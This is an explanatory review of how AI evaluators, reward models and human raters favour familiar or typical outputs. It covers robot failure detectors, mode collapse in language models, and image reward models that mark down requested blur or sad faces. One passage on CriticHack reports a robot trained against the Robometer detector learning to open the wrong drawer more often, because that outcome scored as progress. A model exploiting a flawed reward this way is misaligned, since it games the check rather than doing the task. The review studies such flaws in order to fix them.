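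A few studies report false rejection rates or give enough figures to calculate them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the share of successes it accepted and the share of failures it rejected. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect failures, was at the other extreme. On 30 successes and 30 failures from its own developers' data, it rejected all the failures but also 28 of the successes, a false rejection rate of 93%.

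RoboFAC-7B's developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in their test were failures, so a detector that rejected everything would have done almost as well. The model isn't an example of prototype bias, since it rejected nearly every success, typical or not. Other detectors err in the opposite direction. Navasardyan and colleagues informally inspected the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the strongest models they tested, and found that it tended to call an attempt successful when the evidence was unclear.

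*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for a detector called Robometer. In a simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer, and Robometer counted an attempt as a success if it gave it a probability of success above 0.6. Robometer rejected 27% of the real successes and accepted 89% of the attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

The mistake carried over when Luo and colleagues trained a robot to maximise Robometer's score. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. They explain that opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores far above most other failures. The detector's score seems to depend more on how an attempt looks than on which drawer the instruction named. Such a detector could also undervalue a success that looks wrong, but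 the experiment did not include successes chosen to look unusual.

Unfamiliar surroundings may also lead to false rejections. Chen's detector, RoboJev, had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on a type of robot it had trained on and 78.2% on attempts from labs and robots it had not trained on. In the unfamiliar labs, it often underestimated the probability that an attempt had succeeded, though Chen does not report false rejections separately. The unfamiliar attempts may simply have been harder to judge, because general models that Chen had not trained on either set had similar drops in accuracy. GPT-6 Astra fell from 93.3% to 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.9% to 73.9%.

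Some detectors score each step of an attempt as well as the result, so they can penalise an unusual route to a valid result. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The median specialised model reported a setback in a quarter of the steps in which the task was advancing. They point out that a detector measuring distance from a goal image can score a necessary detour, such as moving the arm back to get a better grip, as a loss of progress.

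Liang and colleagues built four sets of difficult videos for their benchmark, showing motion without the intended effect, wrong objects or destinations, results that the robot later undid, and views that hide the outcome. The first three sets test whether a detector accepts failures that resemble successes, and the fourth tests whether it can handle missing evidence. No set tests whether it accepts successes that look unusual.

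The published false rejection rates don't separate common successes from uncommon ones either. Luo and colleagues' drawer simulation could make that comparison possible, because it records how far each drawer moved and so shows which attempts succeeded without relying on the detector. A researcher could sort the successful attempts by how the robot opened the drawer, for example by pulling the handle or hooking the top edge, and check whether the 27% that Robometer rejected mostly used the less common method.

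## Human ratings that favour familiar text

People who judge a chatbot's answers may prefer familiar text, which would bias the reward model even if the answers were a fair sample and the learner made no mistakes. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this preference is widespread and a major cause of mode collapse. In their example, a chatbot answers five separate requests for a joke about coffee with the same pun.

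Zhang and colleagues call raters' preference for familiar text typicality bias, and they base the idea on psychology. People tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. When Rosch asked students to rate how typical different birds and pieces of furniture were, she told them that typicality had nothing to do with liking. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people who rate text don't separate the two.

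### Equally correct answers with different ratings

Their main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). One language model wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, many of which asked it to rewrite, summarise or extract information from a text. About 200 raters in the United States scored each answer separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A correct answer had to include all the relevant facts and contain no errors.

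Because HelpSteer has separate scores for correctness and helpfulness, Zhang and colleagues could compare answers that raters considered equally correct. They found 6,874 pairs of such answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. They measured each answer's typicality as the average log-probability of its tokens (words or parts of words) under a base model, given the text before each token. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which only the difference in this average predicts which answer has the higher helpfulness score.

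Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more likely under the base model. The fitted weight on the difference in likelihood was 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. With the Llama weight, an answer's chance of getting the higher score rises from about 41% when its likelihood is one standard deviation below its rival's to about 59% when it is one standard deviation above. The increase is 17 points with Llama and 19 with GLM. Zhang and colleagues also analysed 28,283 pairs without matching them, adjusting for the difference in correctness, and got weights of 0.46 and 0.49.

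The analyses apparently excluded pairs with equal helpfulness scores, since these have no winner. HelpSteer's 37,120 answers could form about 55,000 pairs, roughly twice as many as the larger analysis used. If ties were excluded, the 17 to 19 points describe only pairs whose helpfulness scores differed, and the average effect over all equally correct pairs would be smaller.

Zhang and colleagues then took 2,500 pairs from each of four more datasets and measured likelihood with five smaller base models. They counted how often the preferred answer was also the more likely one, which would happen half the time if preference and likelihood were unrelated.

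| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Preferred answer was likelier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 52–56% of pairs |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56–61% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture of sources | 59–62% |

These figures are weaker evidence of a human bias. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback, so that row is not direct evidence about people. The lowest figure for the summaries, 51.6%, has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also did not match these pairs on correctness, so raters may have preferred the likelier answers because more of them were right.

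That explanation is plausible for HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness scores, compared with 0.85 in the first dataset. Raters therefore usually found the more helpful answer more correct too. Because they scored the two separately, researchers could repeat the matched comparison on HelpSteer2. They would also have better ratings, since at least three people scored each answer.

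### How a slight preference can grow

A preference of this size would not by itself make a chatbot tell one joke every time. Zhang and colleagues argue that training greatly magnifies it. Developers commonly train a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, R(y) the reward, and b the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise the average, over the trained model's own answers, of:

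R(y) − b · log(q(y) / p(y))

At the best possible q, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this average. The expression must therefore have the same value for every answer, and solving for q gives:

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(R(y) / b)

Now suppose the reward has two parts, the answer's true quality r(y) and a typicality bias of strength a:

R(y) = r(y) + a · log p(y)

Since exp(a · log p(y) / b) equals p(y)^(a/b), the trained model becomes:

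q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) · exp(r(y) / b)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of p(y). Without a bias, a is zero and the power is 1, so the answers keep their proportions from the base model. Any positive a raises the power above 1, which shifts probability from rarer answers to more common ones.

Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers in the ratio 60 to 40, and that a is 0.5 and b is 0.1. The power is then 1 + 0.5/0.1, or 6, so the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5^6, or 11.4, and the answers end near 92 to 8. The bias behind this change is small. It gives the more common answer a reward advantage of 0.5 · log(1.5), or 0.2, which by the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to raters choosing it 55% of the time. The penalty b matters as much as the bias a. With b at 1, the two answers would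 end near 65 to 35, and with b at 0.05, near 99 to 1.

The fitted weight of 0.57 can't be used directly as a in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. In an answer of 100 tokens, roughly the average length in HelpSteer, the sum is 100 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.0057 on the sum. With b at 0.1, the power is 1.057, and two answers of this length that start at 60 to 40 end near 61 to 39.

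Training would push answers much further apart if they differed more in predictability. In the matched pairs, a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. With b at 0.1, training would multiply the likelier answer's advantage by exp(3.5), or about 33. The derivation shows how a typicality bias could produce mode collapse, but the degree of collapse depends on the penalty and on how predictable the competing answers are. The 92 to 8 result is an illustration, not an estimate for any real chatbot.

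The same mathematics also supports a rival explanation. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that common settings of the training objective lead to collapse whatever raters prefer. With a weak penalty, small differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. If b is 0.001, their example of a low value, a reward gap of 0.01 makes one answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. The gap could come from typicality bias, but also from a preference for longer answers or random error in the reward model.

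Exactly equal rewards leave the base model's proportions unchanged, so an answer that the base model almost never gives remains almost absent, however weak the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of good answers that the base model rarely gives until the objective favours all the good answers equally. In the example of 60 to 40 with b at 0.1, the rarer answer would need an extra 0.1 · log(1.5), or 0.04. They report that this kind of adjustment made the outputs of language models and of models that design molecules more varied without making them worse.

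### What likelihood may stand for

In the HelpSteer data, among answers with equal correctness scores, the more predictable ones tend to get higher helpfulness scores. This doesn't prove that raters like predictability itself, because predictable text may be better in ways that correctness doesn't cover.

Coherence is the most obvious candidate. HelpSteer's raters scored it separately, as the consistency and clarity of expression, and their scores correlated at 0.63 with those for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues did not match their pairs on coherence. Likelihood is also a standard way to measure it, and Wang and colleagues used likelihood under a base model as an automatic measure of how coherent a chatbot's answers were. Part of the fitted weight may therefore reflect raters' dislike of muddled answers, which a reward for helpfulness ought to penalise.

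For example, two summaries of a report might contain the same facts and no errors, but one is written in clear sentences and the other is a jumble. A base model would probably assign the clear one a higher probability, but it is also more useful, so a rater who prefers it has made no mistake.

The correctness scores are also imprecise. According to Wang and colleagues' later paper, only one person rated each answer in the first HelpSteer. When they began collecting HelpSteer2, agreement between raters on correctness was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two answers given the same score by single raters may well differ in correctness. If the base model assigns a higher probability to the more correct one, some of the effect of correctness will look like an effect of typicality.

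Researchers could check part of this by adding HelpSteer's coherence scores to the regression. If the weight on likelihood fell to zero, typicality bias would seem much less probable. But a fall would be hard to interpret, because raters may judge text clearer because it is familiar, and adjusting for coherence would then remove some of the bias. A cleaner test would use pairs of texts, one conventional and one unusual, that experts have edited to be equally good.

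Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that such pairs are hard to produce. They raised the sampling temperature of Zephyr, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, so that it chose less probable words more often. This made the stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map. They scored four pairs without knowing which story was which, and gave all four ordinary stories 5 out of 5 and the higher-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4.

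Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They read eight pairs across both attempts and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower for coherence and completeness, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers picked four of them for being extreme. Still, the results show how people with no special liking for familiar text could choose it most of the time.

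Likelihood also measures how predictable the wording is, which can differ from how common the idea is. A writer can describe a strange idea in plain words, and a rater who favours plain words would not necessarily mark it down. The chopsticks and the round table are unusual in content, so the HelpSteer result is relevant to them only if unusual content also tends to be less predictable as text.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

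Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no new training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke, then picks one at random or according to those probabilities. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a single joke, but a varied set when the user asks for a range of jokes. The published abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* (ICML, 2026) adds that the prompt relieves the pressure to give a single "typical" answer.

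They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, using models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. For each topic they collected 30 texts and measured how much the texts differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the models.

| Task | One text per request | Five per request | Five per request, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
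| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised the score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one text at a time. Most of the gain came from asking for several texts at once. A plain list of five achieved about 60% of the improvement for stories, two-thirds for poems and almost 90% for jokes. When people rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 to 4, the plain list again produced most of the gain for jokes, with averages of 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, the plain list barely changed the average rating (2.76, compared with 2.74 for single requests), while adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

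Another of their experiments used questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state". The answers are easy to check, and no state is more correct than another. When asked 100 times for a single answer, the models gave on average only 10% of the different correct answers. With verbalized sampling they gave 67%, and with a plain list 64%. The share of answers that were correct fell only from 100% to 96%. The models could evidently still give the less common answers, but almost never did when asked for a single answer.

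The success of this remedy doesn't show that raters caused the problem, because asking for several answers could recover variety that a model had lost for any reason, including narrow examples or a weak penalty. Zhang and colleagues also note that generating several candidates takes more time and computing than generating one, and that writing quality fell somewhat for smaller models with this method.

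Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) point out in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that verbalized sampling also has no memory from one request to the next. They studied 44,782 stories from 20 language models, in which names such as Elara and Elias recur constantly. In their method, a model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes several sets of names with probabilities. This alone reduced the chance that two characters share a name by 89% on average. Adding a tracker that penalises names the model has already used often brought the reduction to 95%. When they banned the most common names, the models began to overuse others.

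### At which stage the variety disappears

If raters' preferences were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the loss of variety should occur when models learn from those preferences. This stage usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate example answers. Many open models then use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without fitting a separate reward model.

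Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of training Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 45.4. With single requests, the score fell to 20.8 after training to imitate examples, and to 10.8 after preference training. About 70% of the loss occurred before preference training, which therefore cannot explain most of it, although it nearly halved the variety that remained. With verbalized sampling, the score after preference training was about 30, or two-thirds of the base model's.

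Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from every training stage and several versions trained on different data. They tested 13 of these models on 15 tasks, such as summarising, programming and writing stories, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

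| Version of Olmo 3 | Change after imitating examples | Change after preference training | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Stage skipped | Stage skipped | −7% | 93% |

All percentages are shares of the base model's variety. Nearly all of the Think version's loss occurred while it was imitating examples from only two other language models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage, but more from preference training. The two versions are not fully independent, because the developers started Instruct from the Think model after its first stage. The broader examples then restored some of the variety that model had lost. Even so, Karouzos and colleagues make a good case that the choice of examples strongly affects when a model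 loses variety and how sharply.

A model that imitates narrow examples will give narrow answers even if no rater prefers one valid answer to another, so this cause is separate from typicality bias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues mention a clear case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern of stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Raters might still have had an indirect influence, because language models write many of the examples that other models imitate. If human preferences narrowed the model that wrote the examples, the models that imitate them will be narrow too.

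Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a base model gives many wrong answers, and wrong answers can differ in more ways than right ones. On a test of following precise instructions, Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On a set of programming problems, 38% remained, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes. Stories from the Think and Instruct versions were less than half as varied as the base model's, but a language model acting as judge chose them more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge chose them only about half of the time.

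Karouzos and colleagues conclude that only developers can fix the loss of variety, by changing how they train a model, and that users can't fix it when they use the model. They base this on an experiment in which making Think answer without its usual written reasoning did not restore variety. Their conclusion seems too broad, because verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt, recovered much of the variety in other models.

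### The same models as writers and judges

Preference training could also make a model favour familiar text. Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and a model with this bias would pass it on to the next model trained on its ratings. To test whether preference training has this effect, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and OLMo-2, from their base models through each stage of training. At every stage, the models wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

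The models' stories became more predictable, mostly when the models learned to imitate example answers. The researchers measured this with the base model of the other family, which had shared no training with the writer. Compared with stories written before either training stage, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after the imitation stage and 24.0% less surprising after preference training. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. Preference training further increased the stories' predictability when measured with each family's own fully trained model, partly because a model's own writing is easy for it to predict.

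The same models hardly changed as judges. For each of 200 pairs, Nik Khah and Bahreini recorded the probability that a model gave to each story being the better one, and checked how this varied with predictability when length was held constant. No trained judge favoured the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten prompts. They calculate that the true increase could be up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. For pairs that differed that much, the weights that Zhang and colleagues fitted to human ratings would give the more predictable answer an advantage of 11 to 13 points over an even chance.

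The comparison is loose, because Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training increased the preference, not its full size. OLMo-2's base model already favoured predictable stories by about 2.5 points on an average pair. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that language models give predictable text higher scores than people do. A judge could therefore favour familiar text because it was first trained to predict text, not because of human ratings.

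The study's design also makes it hard to separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for polished ones. Each pair compared stories from two stages of training, and the later stories were both more predictable and more polished. A judge that preferred polish would therefore seem to prefer predictability, and one that liked polish but disliked predictability could seem neutral. The study gives no sign that training adds a strong preference for familiar text to small models, but it doesn't test larger ones. It also doesn't contradict the HelpSteer result, which concerns people.

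Asking a judge to reward creativity may not be a safe way to counteract typicality. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which was "better", but when asked which was "more creative", both base models passed and every trained model failed. After the imitation stage, Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

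### Models that vary too much

Mode collapse is usually judged by comparing a model with its base model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people instead. They calculate the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same, then divide the model's probability by the probability for people. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. A higher ratio indicates mode collapse, and a lower one indicates what they call over-dispersion, in which the model's answers vary more than people's.

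Suppose 60% of people give one answer and 40% give another. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If a model gives the same answers 92% and 8% of the time, two of its responses agree with probability 0.85, so its ratio is 0.85/0.52, or 1.64. A model that gives them equally often has a ratio of 0.96 and is slightly too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chatbots, two Gemma and two Qwen models. In one experiment, the models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the four were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. In another experiment, the models wrote Python programs, and the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Some of Qwen's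 extra variety may have come from programs that did not work, because the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, while the human programs were all accepted solutions.

Training on more human answers corrected both errors. After training on more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller sets sometimes made the errors worse, and one Qwen model started close to the human level of variety but became much too uniform before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model that learns the distribution of people's answers closely enough must match their variety.

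Their results fit those from Olmo 3. Imitating examples reduced the variety of a model's output when the examples came from two other models, but brought it close to human variety when the examples were a large sample of what people say. So imitation does not have to cause collapse if the examples are representative and numerous enough. But a model trained this way copies people's habits, which may also be narrow, just as the robot laid round tables only as often as its user photographed them.

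## Reward models that mark down unusual pictures and dialects

A preference for the familiar is easier to identify as a mistake when the prompt asks for something unusual than when raters are choosing among equally correct answers. For example, an artist may ask an image generator for a blurred street, clashing colours or a miserable face. A reward model is then wrong if it scores a sharp, cheerful picture above one that follows the prompt. It may have learned its raters' taste, favoured whatever was common in its training data, or misinterpreted the prompt.

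### Asking for an unattractive picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should not train image generators towards a single standard of beauty. To test how reward models handle requests that depart from that standard, they took 300 captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they selected two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour and emotion, and looked up how an existing guide for human raters describes a bad result for each quality. A language model then rewrote the caption to ask for those bad results. For instance, a caption about a dog on a beach might become a request for the same dog in murky light and clashing colours.

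Image generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL, a large model that takes images and text, judged which picture better fitted the rewritten prompt. Its verdicts agreed well with people's, at 0.80 after correcting for chance. Each reward model then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and was counted as correct if it gave Qwen3-VL's choice the higher score.

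In one case, the prompt asked for poor lighting, visual noise and no background detail. The reward model HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture with these faults and 11.56 to a clean picture.

| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.381 | 0.385 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| MPS | Yes | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPS | Yes | 0.835 | 0.650 |
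| PickScore | Yes | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| CLIP | No | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| BLIP | No | 0.965 | 0.888 |

HPSv3 chose the wrong picture in about 62% of pairs, so tossing a coin would have worked better. The other accuracies are harder to interpret, because nearly all the pairs have the same right answer. Guo and colleagues also report a measure called F1, which makes it possible to estimate how many. If T is the share of pairs in which a model correctly chose the altered picture, and E is the share in which it was wrong, then:

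F1 = 2T / (2T + E)

For CLIP, E is 0.087 and F1 is 0.954, so T is about 0.90. The altered picture must therefore have been the right answer in about 90% of the pairs or more. (BLIP's F1 of 0.972 is slightly too low to fit this, so its figures may contain an error.) A scorer that ignored the prompt would have had an accuracy of at least 0.90, higher than PickScore's, if it always chose the altered picture, and 0.10 or less if it always chose the ordinary one.

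Accuracy in this test is therefore little more than the rate at which a model chooses the altered picture. It doesn't distinguish a model that follows the prompt from one that favors blurred pictures whatever the prompt. PickScore's accuracy of 0.851 is almost the same as the 0.853 that Guo and colleagues found for GPT-5-Chat, a general chatbot, so some of PickScore's errors may come from pairs that are hard to judge. GPT-5-Chat's figure would be higher, though, if the researchers had not counted its ties as votes for the ordinary picture.

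AUROC, in the last column, is less sensitive to this imbalance. It is the probability that a model favours the altered picture more strongly in a random pair where that picture is right than in a random pair where it is wrong. A model that always chose the altered picture with equal confidence would score 0.5. HPSv3's 0.385 is lower, as one would expect if it deducts the most from the pictures that carry out the request most fully. But the altered picture was wrong in at most about a tenth of the pairs, so these figures rest on few such cases.

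A more direct test would score the same two pictures under both prompts. The ordinary picture should win under the original caption and the altered one under the rewritten prompt, so a model that ignored the prompt would get one of the two comparisons wrong. Guo and colleagues calculated all four scores for each pair but do not report how often the winner changes with the prompt.

### The comparison with CLIP and BLIP

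The rewritten prompts are long and strange, so a reward model might fail simply because it can't interpret them. CLIP and BLIP learned to match pictures with text without any data on which pictures people like, and both usually chose the picture that fitted the prompt, which helps to rule out this explanation.

Several of the reward models are versions of CLIP or BLIP that developers trained further on human choices. CLIP had an accuracy of 0.913, while PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1, which all started from a CLIP model, ranged from 0.851 down to 0.565. BLIP's accuracy was 0.965, and ImageReward, which started from BLIP, had an accuracy of 0.762. Preference training is the most obvious difference between each reward model and its starting point. The comparison is not exact, because CLIP comes in several sizes and a reward model may have started from a different size from the one tested.

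The argument is weaker for HPSv3, which has the worst results, because it started from a different model, Qwen2-VL, which Guo and colleagues did not test. Qwen2-VL could probably interpret the prompts correctly, since a newer and larger model from the same family served as the judge, but measuring how much HPSv3 lost in preference training would require testing Qwen2-VL itself.

A biased reward model can pass its bias on to an image generator. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev that developers trained to earn high scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore's scores also made more conventionally attractive pictures than its base model, as measured by HPSv3, but it did not fail significantly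 more often. This fits PickScore's better results as a judge, though the two generators also differ in other ways.

Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Flux Krea, which its developers trained on their own team's taste, followed the unusual prompts best of the four Flux models. Guo and colleagues suggest that its narrower target may have preserved some flexibility, or that it did well because it started from an earlier version of Flux with no preference training.

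### Sad faces and grainy photographs

Guo and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, focused on emotion. They generated pictures of happy people with Google's Nano Banana, then used the same model to make the faces angry, fearful or sad while leaving everything else unchanged. Each reward model scored both versions against a prompt that described the negative emotion. The table gives the share of cases in which the reward model correctly scored the unhappy version higher.

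| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

A prompt for an angry face is easy to understand, so these results make misunderstanding an even less likely explanation. But in every pair, the happy picture was the original and the unhappy one was an edited copy. If editing left small flaws, a reward model sensitive to image quality would score the copy lower, while BLIP's scores might not reflect them. Repeating the test with sad originals edited to look happy would show how much such flaws affect the results.

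The generators had a similar weakness. When Guo and colleagues put the four emotions into 30 otherwise neutral prompts, DanceFlux's faces had a BLIP score of 0.61 for happiness when the prompt specified it, but only 0.27 for anger. Flux Dev, the model DanceFlux was made from, scored about 0.5 for both.

A machine made the pictures discussed so far, including their blur and misery. For another test, Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs from AVA, a dataset drawn from photography sites, where blur and grain are more likely to be deliberate. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style and the other only its content. An image generator made a clean picture from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the full caption. The photograph should have scored higher, since the generator had received no instruction about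 style.

On average, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for deliberate blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 for photographs that imitate worn or damaged film.

These differences are large, but the comparison is also between photographs and computer-generated pictures. If HPSv3 gives higher scores to the polish of generated pictures in general, it would mark down a sharp, conventional photograph too. Scoring ordinary photographs and a generated counterpart of each would show how much of the 5.9 points comes from the unusual style.

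HPSv3 also gives low scores to paintings. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* gets 5.23, while polished generated pictures often get between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth out of 12 in an August 2025 ranking of image generators. This is weaker evidence than the photograph test, because the paintings and the generated pictures had different prompts. HPSv3 learned only from comparisons between pictures with the same prompt, so its training doesn't ensure that a 6 for one prompt means the same as a 6 for another.

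Guo and colleagues note that BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, and they conclude that reward models understand these works but penalise them anyway. BLIP's success shows that a model can recognise what the paintings depict, but not that HPSv3 does.

### How HPSv3's data leaves out disagreement

If preference training causes the bias, the source may be in the data. In *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), raters compared two pictures made for the same prompt and chose one based on beauty, fit with the prompt and overall coherence. They made one choice covering all three criteria, so the data does not record when a rater put beauty ahead of fit. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters for HPDv2, an earlier dataset in the same series, were told to put image quality ahead of fit with the prompt. A rater who followed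 that instruction would sometimes have to choose a beautiful picture that did not fit the prompt.

Ma and colleagues then selected for agreement at several points. Before joining, raters had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence among raters went into training. If confidence means the share of raters who agreed, a single dissenter among 19 would exclude a pair, since 18/19 is 94.7%. The real photographs in the dataset also had to score in the top 10% of their category on an automatic predictor of beauty.

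Suppose 13 of 19 raters prefer a crisp portrait and 6 prefer a grainy one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training on this split would push the crisp portrait's reward only log(13/6), or about 0.77, above the grainy one's. But the filter removes the pair. In most of the remaining pairs, nearly all raters agree, so the training data contains much less evidence that some people like grain.

Guo and colleagues argue that the filter discards exactly the cases in which unconventional taste would appear. They add that about 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40 years old. Their criticism is plausible, but a large part of the data did not go through the filter, because Ma and colleagues also used choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made among their own pictures. And if a prompt clearly asked for blur, raters might well agree that the blurred picture was better, so the pair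 would pass the filter. The shortage of such prompts may matter more than the filter. Retraining HPSv3 on the pairs that the filter removed would help settle this, but neither group reports doing so.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) provides more direct evidence of raters' taste in faces. In the study, 47 people ranked sets of four faces after reading that all of them were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they considered more attractive higher, even when asked about image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

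Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial features one at a time and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, between 0.49 and 0.68. It ranked fourth for ImageReward and was not among the top five for CLIP or for another model that did not learn from preference comparisons. They also found that generators trained on preferences can fail to follow an explicit request for an unattractive face.

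Faces that people rated as more familiar did not rank significantly higher, which suggests that raters can favour attractive pictures without favouring familiar ones.

### The case for a default that pleases most people

Developers can defend these reward models on the grounds that most people who ask for a dog on a beach want a sharp, pleasant picture and don't say so. A model that has learned general taste fills in what they leave out. Blur and noise are also usually faults, so a reward model more tolerant of them would accept more failed pictures. Many users would notice those failures, while few would ask for deliberate blur. On this view, HPSv3 works as intended, since it is meant to predict what people in general prefer.

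Guo and colleagues agree that a generator may follow general taste by default, and that the reward models do what their developers claim. But they object to imposing that taste on users who explicitly ask for something else. They argue that lack of clarity is the only quality they tested that could count as a technical fault, and that photographers use even this on purpose. They also point out that Nano Banana and GPT-Image produce both conventional and unconventional pictures well, so developers do not have to sacrifice one for the other.

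The defence works for a prompt that leaves the style open, but not for one that specifies it. HPSv3 receives the prompt along with the picture, and its raters considered how well the two matched. If a user asks for murky light, a picture in bright sunshine is wrong even if most other people would like it better. The worry about accepting more failures is reasonable if a developer makes the reward model more tolerant of blur in general, but it is much less of a concern if the model accepts blur only when the prompt requests it.

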